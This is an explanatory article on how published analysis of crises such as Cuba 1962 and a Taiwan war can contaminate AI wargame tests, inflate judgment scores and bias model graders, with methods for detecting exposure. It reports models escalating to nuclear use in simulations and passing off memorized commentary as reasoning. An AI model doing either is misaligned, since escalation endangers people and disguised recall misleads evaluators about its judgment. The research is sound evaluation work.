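# Training-data contamination of published wargame and crisis scenarios

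## Crisis scenarios as tests of AI judgment, and what has been published about them

A large language model generates text after training on an enormous collection of documents. Contamination means that this training text includes a test's scenario, its outcome or commentary on it. The danger is easier to see on a school-style test, where a leaked question usually comes with its answer, than on a test built around an international crisis. Historians, officials and think tanks have written at length about the Cuban Missile Crisis, the outbreak of the First World War and a possible war over Taiwan, so a model that gives shrewd advice in one of these crises may be repeating what they wrote rather than working anything out.

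Militaries have a practical interest in the difference. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how the US Department of Defense set up a task force on generative AI in the summer of 2023 and tested several models in its own experiments. Real crises are rare, and no government would let a model handle one as a test, so much of the evidence about how a model would advise in a real crisis has to come from simulated ones.

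### Wargames and how experts judge them

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions for the sides in a simulated conflict. Some definitions cover only military operations under fixed rules, while the US Defense Department's, quoted in China Focus' *Wargaming Taiwan*, covers any "representation of conflict or competition". A crisis simulation is a wargame centred on political decisions before or during a war, such as whether to send a fleet, what to tell the other government and when to shoot.

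The Schar Strategic Gaming Project's *Crisis Simulation*, a teaching exercise at George Mason University in Virginia, is one example of a crisis scenario. Graduate students played the diplomatic, military and executive branches of Taiwan, Japan and the United States, while another team played China. China opened with a "quarantine" of Taiwan and escalated to an attack. The organizers kept the teams in separate rooms on two floors and gave each one procedures that the others could not see, so players spent much of the exercise guessing what their own allies would do. The executive teams had the final say, and the military teams often felt constrained by them.

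To judge how well a team played on military questions, a designer can write rules that settle the result of each move. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) did this for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in *The First Battle of the Next War*, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They estimated how many troops China could ship across the strait by studying the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands, calculated from weapons data how many missiles it takes to cover an airfield, and applied the same rules in all 24 runs. Experts who dislike a result can at least argue about the rule behind it. However, the players acted as military commanders and made no political or nuclear decisions.

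Political decisions are hard to judge this way, and Heath (2023) explains why in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*. A commander's choice depends mainly on facts about armed forces. A president also weighs the economy, domestic opinion, the reliability of allies and the danger of a wider war, any of which may decide the matter. In a real crisis these facts exist, even if leaders see them poorly, but the designer of an invented crisis has to assume all of them. According to Heath, most designers start from the two countries' current relations and add a triggering incident. This leaves in place all the incentives that have kept the peace so far, so players find the crisis hard to believe. If he is right, a verdict on a player's political decision depends heavily on the assumptions the judge has filled in.

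A crisis has no answer key like that of an arithmetic test. History shows only what followed, once and with whatever luck leaders had, from the decision they made, not what would have followed from the alternatives. So designers rely on people. They let a human team play the adversary and react, debrief the players, or have experts play the same crisis and compare the results. They may also have a human expert or another language model score a player's decisions and reasons. All of these methods bring in someone's prior view of how to act well in such a crisis, and much of what experts think about crises has been published.

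### A crisis near Taiwan, played by experts and by models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same crisis to national security experts and to OpenAI's models. Players read a briefing set in 2026. In April an unusually large group of Chinese bombers enters Taiwan's air defence zone. In May the United States announces a package of missiles and artillery for the island, which may require up to 1,000 American advisers there. China responds in June with exercises that resemble a rehearsal for invasion, and the United States sends a carrier strike group, led by the USS *Ronald Reagan*, near the strait. Chinese coast guard ships and maritime militia (fishing boats under state direction) crowd the American ships. A destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port. A helicopter bringing security personnel to it comes under fire from light weapons, and the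 American commander holds fire.

The players take six roles as deputies on the National Security Council staff, including the deputy secretaries of state and defence and the commander of US forces in the region. They advise the President on whether to switch on a new AI-enabled defence system for the carrier group, and on what terms. The President's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation with China. In the briefing, the designers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly in 70–85% of tests, and told others 95–99%. They also varied whether the crew had basic or thorough training. Each team then described the end state it wanted and chose its orders from a list of seven, which ranged from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs.

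In the second move, the President has switched the system on regardless of what the players recommended. After three days it fires on militia boats and causes heavy casualties. The designers varied only China's reply in this move. In one version of the briefing, China claims the seas around Taiwan as internal waters and asserts control over the island's airspace. In the other, China calls for calm and its boats withdraw. The teams then choose from a second list of options, which includes diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations, a draft and an invasion.

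The models received the same text. A single model simulated a whole team, including its discussion, and the researchers ran 80 games for each configuration. They compared how often human and model teams chose each of the 21 options and computed an aggressiveness score, which was the number of aggressive choices minus the number of de-escalatory ones, adjusted for the total.

The version that Lamparth and colleagues presented at a 2024 conference on AI and ethics has 107 experts in 21 teams and two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An expanded version has 214 experts in 48 teams and adds GPT-4o. In the conference version, GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 13 of the 21 options, and GPT-4 on 8. With the larger group of experts, the counts were 16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Stronger models have long since replaced all three, so these figures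 don't describe current AI. They do show that a model's measured agreement with experts depends on which experts are recruited.

They also don't establish how good the decisions were. Lamparth and colleagues designed the game so that no choice is best, including doing nothing, and they say their division of options into aggressive and de-escalatory is subjective. They classify both gathering foreign intelligence and military action to preserve the status quo as aggressive. The study measures how closely a model resembles a set of experts. Anyone who wants to use the same crisis to test judgment has to add a standard of good play, and would most naturally look for one in what specialists have already written.

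In December 2023 a second group, the National Security Institute at George Mason University, adapted the same scenario for two teams, one of nine human deputies and one with GPT-4 in the same nine roles. Staff members played China and responded to each team separately over three turns. Jaffer and Jones report that the humans authorized force to reach the stranded destroyer, threatened to escort merchant ships through the strait and later imposed sweeping sanctions. GPT-4 ordered the fleet to avoid offensive action and kept proposing high-level talks. The China team backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it seized the islands of Kinmen and Matsu and prepared to invade Taiwan.

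That outcome rests on one playthrough, so it does not prove that firmness was the right answer. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that the China players were Americans and were not fully separated from the human team's deliberations. They published a considered opinion about which moves worked, along with a narrative of the game.

### What the training text may contain

Whether a model could have been trained on a document depends first on the model's training cutoff, the date after which its main training text contains little or nothing. The cutoff is approximate because people keep writing about events for years, which leaves the last months before it thinly covered, and because developers can add newer documents in later rounds of training. A publication date before the cutoff shows that a document was available, but not that it was used, since developers filter what they collect and seldom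 list it.

Contamination should be distinguished from ordinary knowledge. When the China team in the George Mason game threatened trade routes, the human deputies recommended naval escorts because they remembered that the US Navy had escorted tankers through the Persian Gulf in the 1980s, during the war between Iran and Iraq. This was legitimate, since experts are valuable partly because they remember other crises and see which ones apply. A model that draws on the tanker war in a Taiwan scenario is doing something similar. Contamination occurs when the model remembers text about the test itself, or about a case so similar that the model no longer has to work out how the precedent applies.

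Published text about crisis scenarios comes in three kinds: the scenario itself, the historical outcome, and expert commentary on which decisions were good or bad and why. There is plenty of all three for the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962.

President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings at which his advisers discussed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published transcripts in *The Kennedy Tapes* (1997), and the State Department has published memoranda and cables in its series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. A test designer can use these records to reconstruct the situation on almost any day of the crisis, including how the advisers saw the options of an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. The same records may be in a model's training data. In them the advisers argue at length for and against each option, so a model can sound well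 informed by repeating the better arguments.

The outcome is equally well known. Kennedy chose the blockade, which he called a quarantine. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles, and the Americans privately promised to remove their own from Turkey. Accounts of the outcome also include facts that emerged later. Soviet participants disclosed three decades afterwards that their forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear warheads, which would have made an invasion far more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers understood. A model that advises against invading may be relying on this fact, which Kennedy and his advisers did not know.

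Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) made the Cuban missile crisis a standard case in the study of foreign policy, and the psychologist Irving Janis cited it in 1972 as an example of good group decision-making. Dean Acheson, who had taken part and favoured an air strike, credited the result to "plain dumb luck". The historian Sheldon Stern later used the White House tapes to dispute parts of Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*. These commentators do not agree on the right answer, but their writing makes clear which decision most readers admire and the reasons usually given for admiring it.

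Taiwan is different, because the war in question has not happened. No outcome exists to leak. Commentary exists in quantity, however, and some of it is remarkably detailed. Cancian and colleagues published their assumptions, the variations they tried, the results and a chapter of recommendations, with an appendix that lists the conditions of each of the 24 runs. In most runs the invasion failed, at a typical cost to the United States of two aircraft carriers and a large number of cruisers and destroyers. They name four conditions for a successful defence:

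- Taiwanese ground forces hold the line.
- Taiwan has its weapons before the war starts, and US forces, if Washington decides to defend the island, join the fighting quickly.
- The United States can fight from its bases in Japan.
- It can strike the Chinese fleet rapidly and in mass from outside the reach of Chinese defences.

These results are better classed as commentary than as outcomes like Khrushchev's withdrawal. The sinking of two carriers in a wargame follows from rules and assumptions that the designers chose, and a critic who changes an assumption can change the result. Cancian and colleagues gave a separate label, "Ragnarök", to the run in which the United States could not use Japanese bases.

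Think tanks have also published analyses of other games. *Dangerous Straits* (CNAS, 2022), from the Center for a New American Security, covers a game about a war over Taiwan in 2027. CNAS hosted it with the NBC programme *Meet the Press* and published the dilemmas that leaders on both sides might face and the strategies they might adopt. Cancian and colleagues report that the game ended with the use of nuclear weapons. In *Bad Blood*, Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick (2023) gave a committee of the US House of Representatives a recap of a tabletop exercise they had run for its members, with the insights they drew from it. CSIS's *Lights Out?* (2025) examines a blockade rather than an invasion. It concludes from 26 games that a blockade would be damaging and risky for Beijing and could grow into a large war. The Schar project's account of its student exercise says that cautious moves by the American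 and Japanese teams signalled weakness, and that the China team overreached in response.

These games involve some of the same decisions as the scenario by Lamparth and colleagues, though none shares its plot of a crippled destroyer and a misfiring weapon. In that scenario's briefing, Washington moves one carrier group close to the strait and a second toward the region. Cancian and colleagues devote a recommendation to such deployments. They argue that forces sent forward in a crisis to deter an attack may invite one, and they quote the strategist Thomas Schelling: "A fine deterrent can make a superb target." They reject the idea of pulling the ships back if deterrence were about to fail, because allies would see a withdrawal as abandonment, China would choose the day of the attack and could postpone it, and the most exposed forces would need several days to get out of range. They suggest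 instead sending bombers to Hawaii or Australia, which shows resolve from beyond the reach of Chinese missiles.

A player who had read those two pages could make a professional-quality argument about the *Reagan* crisis without having thought about it before. A hypothetical crisis has no outcome to leak, but relevant commentary can still leak when specialists have judged the same decision in a similar scenario, because their judgment carries over. Lamparth and colleagues deliberately kept the real countries in their briefing to see how models behave without anonymization, so the briefing does not hide the connection. Whether such material improves a score depends on the grader as well as the model.

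The published commentary is divided, which limits how much a model could gain by repeating any one piece of it. The human deputies in the George Mason game ordered more naval forces to the region, and their firmness appeared to work. Cancian and colleagues would have worried about where those ships were. A model trained on both texts can draw on respectable arguments for either course, so a tester may still learn something from the model's choice, even where its reasons are uninformative.

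Publication dates and training cutoffs partly determine what the 2024 models could have absorbed. OpenAI's documentation gave cutoffs of September 2021 for the GPT-3.5 model in the study, April 2023 for the GPT-4 model and October 2023 for GPT-4o. *Dangerous Straits* (June 2022) and the big CSIS invasion report (January 2023) were published after the GPT-3.5 cutoff but before the other two. The study's own scenario was new or nearly new. The Hoover Institution at Stanford, where it originated, listed a session of the game on its website for August 2023, and the full text was published with the study.

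More material has since become public. The expanded version of *Human vs. Machine* has an appendix with the complete briefing, both moves, every answer option and the instructions to the models. The study's data, code and materials are also on GitHub under a licence that lets anyone copy them, except for anything that could compromise the human players' privacy. Jaffer and Jones published the George Mason adaptation in May 2024, with both teams' turn-by-turn decisions and an explanation of why one side did better. Releasing materials is worthwhile because it lets other researchers check and repeat a study. But a model with a training cutoff in 2025 or later may have been trained on the scenario, a record of how people played it and an expert account of which moves worked. Running the game again on such a model, even with the same briefing, is therefore not the same test that GPT-4 took.

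## How memorized analysis can raise a judgment score

A test might ask a model to advise a president who has just learned that a rival is placing nuclear missiles on a nearby island. Published analysis can raise the model's score if the model recognizes the Cuban Missile Crisis, recalls how it ended or which decisions analysts admire and why, and then presents this as its own reasoning about the scenario. The grader, a human expert or language model, must then give credit for it because the grader has learned the same analysis. Inflation is the part of the score gained this way.

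Each step can fail. A model may not recognize a case once the names have been replaced, as WarAgent, a simulation of historical wars, does with its countries. A model may also recognize a case without saying so. It can connect missiles on an island with Cuba and never mention Cuba, so a tester has to probe for recognition.

Recall fails if the analysis was never in the training text, appeared there too rarely to be learned, or was lost in later training. It can also be partial. A model may recall that Kennedy chose a blockade, which nearly every account of the Cuban missile crisis mentions, but not the arguments about how to handle a ship that refused to stop, which appear mostly in specialist works.

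Even a well-remembered analysis may not fit the test. In a game with several turns, the adversary reacts to each move, so a model that follows the historical course of events soon faces situations the analysis doesn't cover. In the George Mason game, the human team and GPT-4 faced different crises after the first turn.

The last step fails if the score comes from rules, as in CSIS's invasion game, where the number of ships sunk did not depend on how well anyone argued. It also fails if the grader rejects the usual view of the case or gives points only for details specific to the briefing.

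### Memorizing a text and using it

Researchers have studied the difference between remembering a test and scoring better because of it, though on ordinary benchmarks rather than crisis scenarios. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) distinguished memorization, the storage of test material, from exploitation, the better score that results from it, and measured the two separately in an experiment.

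Magar and Schwartz trained BERT, a 2018 model that learns by filling in missing words, on Wikipedia text mixed with sentences from film reviews, each labeled for sentiment on a five-step scale. They included half of the test sentences, with their labels, in the training text and left out the other half. They measured memorization as how much more often BERT filled in the right label for sentences it had seen than for sentences it had not. Next, they trained BERT in the usual way to classify reviews and measured exploitation as the difference in accuracy between the two halves.

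With 200 copies of the review data in the training text, memorization reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorization was still 15 points, but exploitation fell below 1. Reviews inserted in the last third of training produced no exploitation, although BERT could still fill in many of their labels. Reviews inserted in the first third produced up to 17 points of exploitation, more than expected from how well BERT could fill in their labels.

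Getting a model to recount the Cuban Missile Crisis shows memorization, but doesn't by itself show that the model's score is inflated. A model that fails to recount a case may still score higher because its training data included writing about it.

BERT is tiny by current standards, and picking one of five labels is much simpler than advising a president. Later experiments used larger models. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on text that included benchmark questions. This raised the models' accuracy on those questions, and the gain grew with repetition and model size. Four copies of a question added 5 percentage points for a model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion, trained on the same amount of text. Further training on fresh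 text reduced the gain. When the team added four copies of each question to the training text of a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on those questions rose by 17 points. Another 13% of the remaining training then removed 87% of the increase.

Forgetting probably offsets contamination least when the crisis is famous. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for examples that recur throughout training, and they cite research in which models retained a fact only after training on many paraphrases of it. The Cuban Missile Crisis is described in many kinds of text, from textbooks to film reviews. If a wargame briefing appears on only one website, a large model may process it a few times in training and retain nothing usable.

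The models in that study only had to choose among given answers, which is easier than writing one from memory. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues planted up to 3,162 copies of a set of competition maths problems, with worked solutions, in the training text of small models. Ten copies or fewer had almost no effect on scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. It also shrank for long solutions, particularly when the models picked their words with more randomness, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorized text.

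Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found that models trained on a task's answer scored higher on that task even after it was reworded. Singh wrote new programming tasks, each with an identifying code and four possible values for a missing setting. Nothing in the task revealed the right value, so a model that had not seen the answer could only guess. One copy of each model trained on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half, so every task could be scored with and without exposure. Exposure raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points from about 25%, which is chance level. The gain was 3 to 10 points after a paraphrase and 3 to 6 after a change to the surrounding database or program.

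The two results probably differ because the models had stored different things. The small models in the maths study had learned strings of words, which no longer matched when the wording changed. Singh's models, with 7 and 31 billion parameters, had learned to link a code with a value, and every rewording kept the code. Crisis commentary is more like the code. A model can score by linking missiles in Cuba with a blockade, a way out for Khrushchev and a quiet trade, in any wording, without reproducing a page of *Essence of Decision*. Asking for a long memo therefore offers little protection.

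None of these percentages applies to a crisis test, because most of a model's training text about crises is discussion. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a copied test item, a paraphrase of it, its source document and a later discussion of the test raise scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees.

### What a player who only recites would score

How far recall can carry a player depends on what the grader gives points for. The following example is invented, including all its numbers.

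A grader scores advice on whether to blockade an island where a rival is installing missiles. The sheet has ten items worth one point each. Seven of them appear in published commentary on Cuba:

- compare a blockade with an air strike and an invasion
- prefer the step that gives the opponent time to reconsider
- avoid calling it a blockade
- line up allies before the announcement
- keep tight control of the ships
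- open a private channel
- have a concession ready

The other three depend on the briefing. The player should notice that two intelligence reports contradict each other, that the available fleet can cover only one of two sea lanes, and that an ally holds an election in the same week.

A player that recites the seven published points without analyzing the briefing scores 7 out of 10, which is enough to pass if the pass mark is 6.

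A score of 7 from recitation alone assumes that the model recognizes the case and recalls every point, and that the grader credits each one. Suppose instead that the model recognizes the case 90% of the time, then recalls any given point 80% of the time, and that the grader credits a recalled point 90% of the time. The expected score drops to 7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 4.5.

Real players combine memory with some ability. Let *p* be the chance that a player works out any given item without recall. The expected score without recall is 10*p*. If recall supplies all seven published items, the expected score rises to 7 + 3*p*, an inflation of 7(1 − *p*).

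| Player | Seven published items | Three briefing items | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites only (*p* = 0) | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Mediocre judgment (*p* = 0.5), no recall | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Mediocre judgment, full recall | 7 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Good judgment (*p* = 0.9), no recall | 6.3 | 2.7 | 9 |
| Good judgment, full recall | 7 | 2.7 | 9.7 |

Recall adds 3.5 points to the mediocre player's score and only 0.7 to the good one's, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 1.2. The remaining gap comes entirely from the three briefing items. With so few items, a mediocre player misses all of them one time in eight, and its results are then identical to the reciter's.

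There is evidence that contamination often raises scores without changing which model ranks higher. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared how 47 public models did on the original questions of four benchmarks and on paraphrases of them. The comparison detected contamination in models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test, which scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording after a correction for difficulty. Among the public models, the original and paraphrased questions produced almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

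Rankings stay stable in this way when all the models have had similar exposure. In the example, a mediocre player who recalls all the commentary (8.5) beats a player with *p* = 0.8 who has read none of it (8). Unequal exposure is a realistic worry in crisis tests, since models have different training cutoffs. Even a stable ranking doesn't help a government that wants to know whether the best model's advice is good enough to use.

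### Why graders may not notice

The grader in the example gives a recited point the same credit as a reasoned one because the two look alike when written down. Experts normally take an apt precedent, the right vocabulary and the standard objections as signs that someone has thought hard about a problem, and in people they usually are, since acquiring them takes years. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical treatment of AI, argues that tests which reward the look of a correct answer measure "fluency in the conventions of expert discourse" and not the reasoning it normally indicates.

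Some wargames judge an AI system partly by whether experts find its behaviour familiar. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason had an AI system play Russia in an invented Arctic crisis against NATO defence attachés, partly to see whether it behaved in ways that experts "would recognize as realistic". That is a sensible test for a stand-in for Russia, but experts recognize what resembles the Russia they have read and written about, so a system that reproduces the usual analysis has an advantage over one that makes an original but plausible move. The advantage is limited, as NSI judged the system weak on leaders' psychology, strategic culture and friction between institutions.

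Experimental evidence is easier to find for model graders. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that models gave higher scores than human graders did to text with low perplexity, meaning text the model itself would have predicted, whether or not the model had written it. The standard account of the missile crisis is about the most predictable text on the subject, so a model grader with this bias would tend to overrate it.

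Agreement between the grader and the player is weak evidence that the player reasoned well. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) explains that two models may agree because each reached the answer by reasoning, because both trained on the same leaked material, or because they share a training history. Using a grader from another developer removes only some of the overlap. According to the survey of earlier work in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), model graders favour models that behave like them, even when they are not grading their own text. The survey adds that a grader can also prefer related models because their answers are better, so favouritism takes careful work to prove.

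Memorization can also undermine the usual checks on a model grader. One check is to compare its scores with those of human experts. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which concerns the grading of search results, raises the possibility that a grader agrees with the human ratings because it saw them in training. Published expert ratings of a wargame would create the same problem. Another check is to give the grader a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped correct reference answers for wrong ones and found that model graders often failed to follow the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The experiment covered question answering, not strategic advice, but a designer whose reference answer departs from the textbook view of a crisis can't assume that a model grader will follow it.

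In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) studied model graders in a setting close to wargaming. AI judges set the difficulty of 378 player actions from nine scripted games about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. Epstein kept the dice rolls fixed so that any change in the result came from the judge.

Running the same judge a second time changed 3–6% of the outcomes when the judge could only adjust a difficulty set by the rulebook, and 14–16% when it set the difficulty itself. Replacing one developer's model with another's added about 3 percentage points to these figures, but nine games are too few to confirm that difference. A panel of four models from different developers overturned 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, yet the total number of successes changed by only 8, so a check of the pass rate would have missed most of the changes. The panel members made 1,511 individual rulings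 and never used the option to say they were not sure.

This preprint has not been peer reviewed. It has no correct rulings to compare against and does not test whether judges reward memorized commentary. It mainly measures inconsistency, but a contaminated grader might lean the same way every time. Averaging over many runs reduces inconsistency but does not remove a consistent bias. A panel corrects a bias only if its members are biased in different ways, which is doubtful when all of them were trained on the same books about Cuba. Epstein mentions an incident from a separate benchmark on clinical policy in which eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer and an AI auditor agreed with them over the primary source. This is a single anecdote, but a shared misreading of a historical crisis could produce similar agreement.

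Epstein found that one conclusion of the exercise, which rested on 15 rulings, changed under four of the six AI adjudicators, while another, which rested on 190 rulings, held up in the first run of all six. This result applies directly to the grading sheet because, in the invented example, the evidence that a player can read a briefing rests on only three rulings.

### When recall costs points

Memory can also lower a score. A model that remembers later disclosures, such as the Soviet tactical warheads in Cuba, will sometimes rely on them. A careful grader judges a decision by what the player could have known at the time, and so should mark that reasoning down even while agreeing with the conclusion. A model that knows Khrushchev backed down may also treat his retreat as close to certain and neglect to plan for a refusal.

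A remembered consensus may also be out of date. The American promise to remove the missiles from Turkey was secret for years, and accounts written then tend to credit American firmness alone. A model that relies on them might advise against any trade and lose the point awarded for having a concession ready. Advice about Taiwan goes out of date faster, since it depends on missile stocks and access to bases at the time of writing. If a model grader has learned the same outdated view, the player may not lose any points.

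In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe the crudest failure, from their own experiments. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened in the game, though they don't report how many games they ran. A grader who looked at the board would have had little reason to reward the invasion, which in reality destroyed Napoleon's army.

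Magar and Schwartz saw a hint of a similar trade-off in BERT. Its results varied with the random starting point of the final training stage, and two of the three starting points that produced the most exploitation were also among the three worst on sentences BERT had not seen. Because gains and losses from memory can cancel out, memory may have shaped a model's answers even if the model does no better on a famous crisis than on an obscure one.

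### One crisis or a whole literature

A model also absorbs general habits of argument from strategic writing, and these may affect its play in crises that nobody has written about. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) uses these habits to explain why models escalate so quickly in some simulations. The paper responds to a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which three leading models played nuclear crises against one another and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

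Panda and Reddie consider this unsurprising. Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and other classic writers on nuclear strategy wrote about threats, commitment and resolve. Surveys and wargames on nuclear decisions mostly start when leaders are already considering nuclear use. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. Governments add to the imbalance. Deterrence works only if adversaries believe the threats, so officials overstate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. They voice their doubts in private meetings, which leave little text for training a model.

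They offer this as a plausible explanation and acknowledge that nobody can say with confidence how a model weighs such influences. They also note that the idea is not new. Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack* reports that an earlier team made a similar point, that most research on international relations concerns how nations escalate.

This kind of influence differs from contamination by a specific case because no answer has leaked. A lean towards coercion would appear in new scenarios as well as old ones, and presumably in a real crisis, so testers should want to measure it. It distorts the score only when the grader has the same lean. A grader trained on the same authors may mark a well-phrased threat as sound strategy, which would raise the score of a model that tends to recommend threats.

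League and Dawson doubt that the training text is the main cause of escalation. They had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. At first the players set their own aims, and they avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets rather than from the model's disposition.

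They ran each version only a few times and say that this cannot decide between the explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The first two versions did not assign goals, and players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. The explanations are also compatible, since an instruction to win may trigger escalation while the model takes its idea of how to win from the strategic literature. The version with the extra weapons fits Panda and Reddie's explanation least well, because a strong lean towards coercion should have appeared there, but a few runs are weak evidence against it.

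League and Dawson propose a larger experiment with a few hundred runs. It would use one model version and one scenario, and vary only whether players receive goals or set them, and whether they pick moves from a menu or write their own. This would show how much of the escalation comes from the design of the game. It could not test the claim about training text, because that would require comparing models trained on different collections of text. An easier first step might be to test whether a model escalates more or less when its instructions are in Mandarin or Russian, another question that League and Dawson raise. They cite research showing that models prompted in the language of a country where the state controls the press give answers friendlier to that country's government, so the language of a prompt can at least change which part of the training text a model draws on.

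## How to test whether a model already knows a scenario

Before running a crisis test, a tester can check in five ways whether the model already knows the scenario: search the training text for the briefing, estimate from the model's word probabilities whether it trained on a passage, ask it to continue a published text, ask it to identify the crisis with the names removed, or ask it what happened next. The search requires access to the training text, and the estimate requires word probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. Anyone who can chat with the model can run the other three checks. The evidence on how well these checks work comes from encyclopedia articles, web pages and programming problems, not from wargames.

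### Searching the training text

An overlap search cuts a test into short sequences of words and looks up each one in the training text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at every word, and calculated the share of pieces that occur somewhere in the collection:

η = (pieces found at least once) / (all pieces)

"Infini-gram mini" indexes 46 terabytes of text, including three web crawls from early 2025, so that anyone can look up a phrase within seconds. It counts a test item as clean if less than 20% of the item's short excerpts appear in that text, dirty if 80% or more do, and suspicious in between. Of 24 benchmarks, 12 showed more than trivial overlap, and contamination reached 40% in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Most of the contaminated questions appeared together with their answers.

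A tester could look up a wargame briefing in the same index. A high η would show that the briefing is on the web in roughly its original wording, but not that a particular model trained on it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) can check for this in the OLMo models, whose training data is public, by matching a model's output word for word against everything it trained on.

Most developers keep their training text secret, so outsiders depend on the developers' own searches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a search for eight-word sequences from 208 benchmarks. The developers found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of their data, and removed the matching documents only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. Lists of benchmarks used in such searches are unlikely to include a think tank's wargame.

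The thresholds can also miss contamination. Suppose a web page quotes the most important 60 words of a 500-word briefing and adds an expert's verdict. Only about a tenth of the briefing's pieces match, so it counts as clean, although the page contains most of what a model needs to score well.

Rewording is a bigger problem. The *K2-Horizon* developers acknowledge that their search misses paraphrased and translated items. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) warns that an overlap search can miss translated test items that still raise scores, which matters for crises with a large literature in Chinese or Russian. Invented names also make matches harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes how renaming the variables in computer code breaks long matches into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer comes up first.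 A tester who has renamed a crisis should therefore search for the original wording.

Searching by meaning catches more because it can find reworded copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) took programming problems from two benchmarks, retrieved 100 of the training texts most similar to each, and checked whether any posed the same problem in different words. Most problems had at least one such duplicate, and the standard filters removed few of these. Searching by meaning would also suit crisis commentary better, but it still requires publicly available training text, and someone has to decide when two essays about brinkmanship make the same point.

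### Estimating exposure from the model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It tends to assign higher probabilities to the tokens in text from its training data than to those in new text. Membership inference tests use this difference. They run a passage through the model, calculate a score from the probabilities, and classify the passage as seen if the score is above a threshold.

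The best known of these tests, Min-K% Prob, comes from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It uses only the most surprising tokens, on the theory that an unseen passage will contain a few words the model did not expect:

Min-K% Prob(*x*) = (1/*E*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

Here *x* is the passage, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to a token given the tokens before it. The sum covers only the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and *E* is the number of tokens in that group. Shi and colleagues set *k* to 20, so the score for a ten-token passage is the average log probability of its two least likely tokens. Probabilities of 2% and 5% give a score of −3.5. Probabilities of 20% and 30% give −1.4, and this higher score points towards exposure.

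The tester has to set the threshold using passages already known to be in or out of the training data. To test GPT-3, Shi and colleagues used excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorized and from 50 books first published in 2023. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen passage scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Min-K% Prob reached 0.88 on the books and averaged 0.72 on Wikipedia articles about events, with articles from before 2017 as the seen set and articles from 2023 or later as the unseen set.

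The dates of the passages strongly affected the results. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five membership inference tests on models with public training data. When the unseen Wikipedia articles came from the same period as the seen ones, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.52 on the largest model. When the unseen articles dated from August 2023 onwards, the AUC rose to 0.72. Much of the apparent success came from new topics and vocabulary. This would also explain why paraphrasing the passages in the original Min-K% Prob paper lowered the AUC by at most 0.02. Comparing an account of October 1962 with a crisis scenario written last month would introduce the same error.

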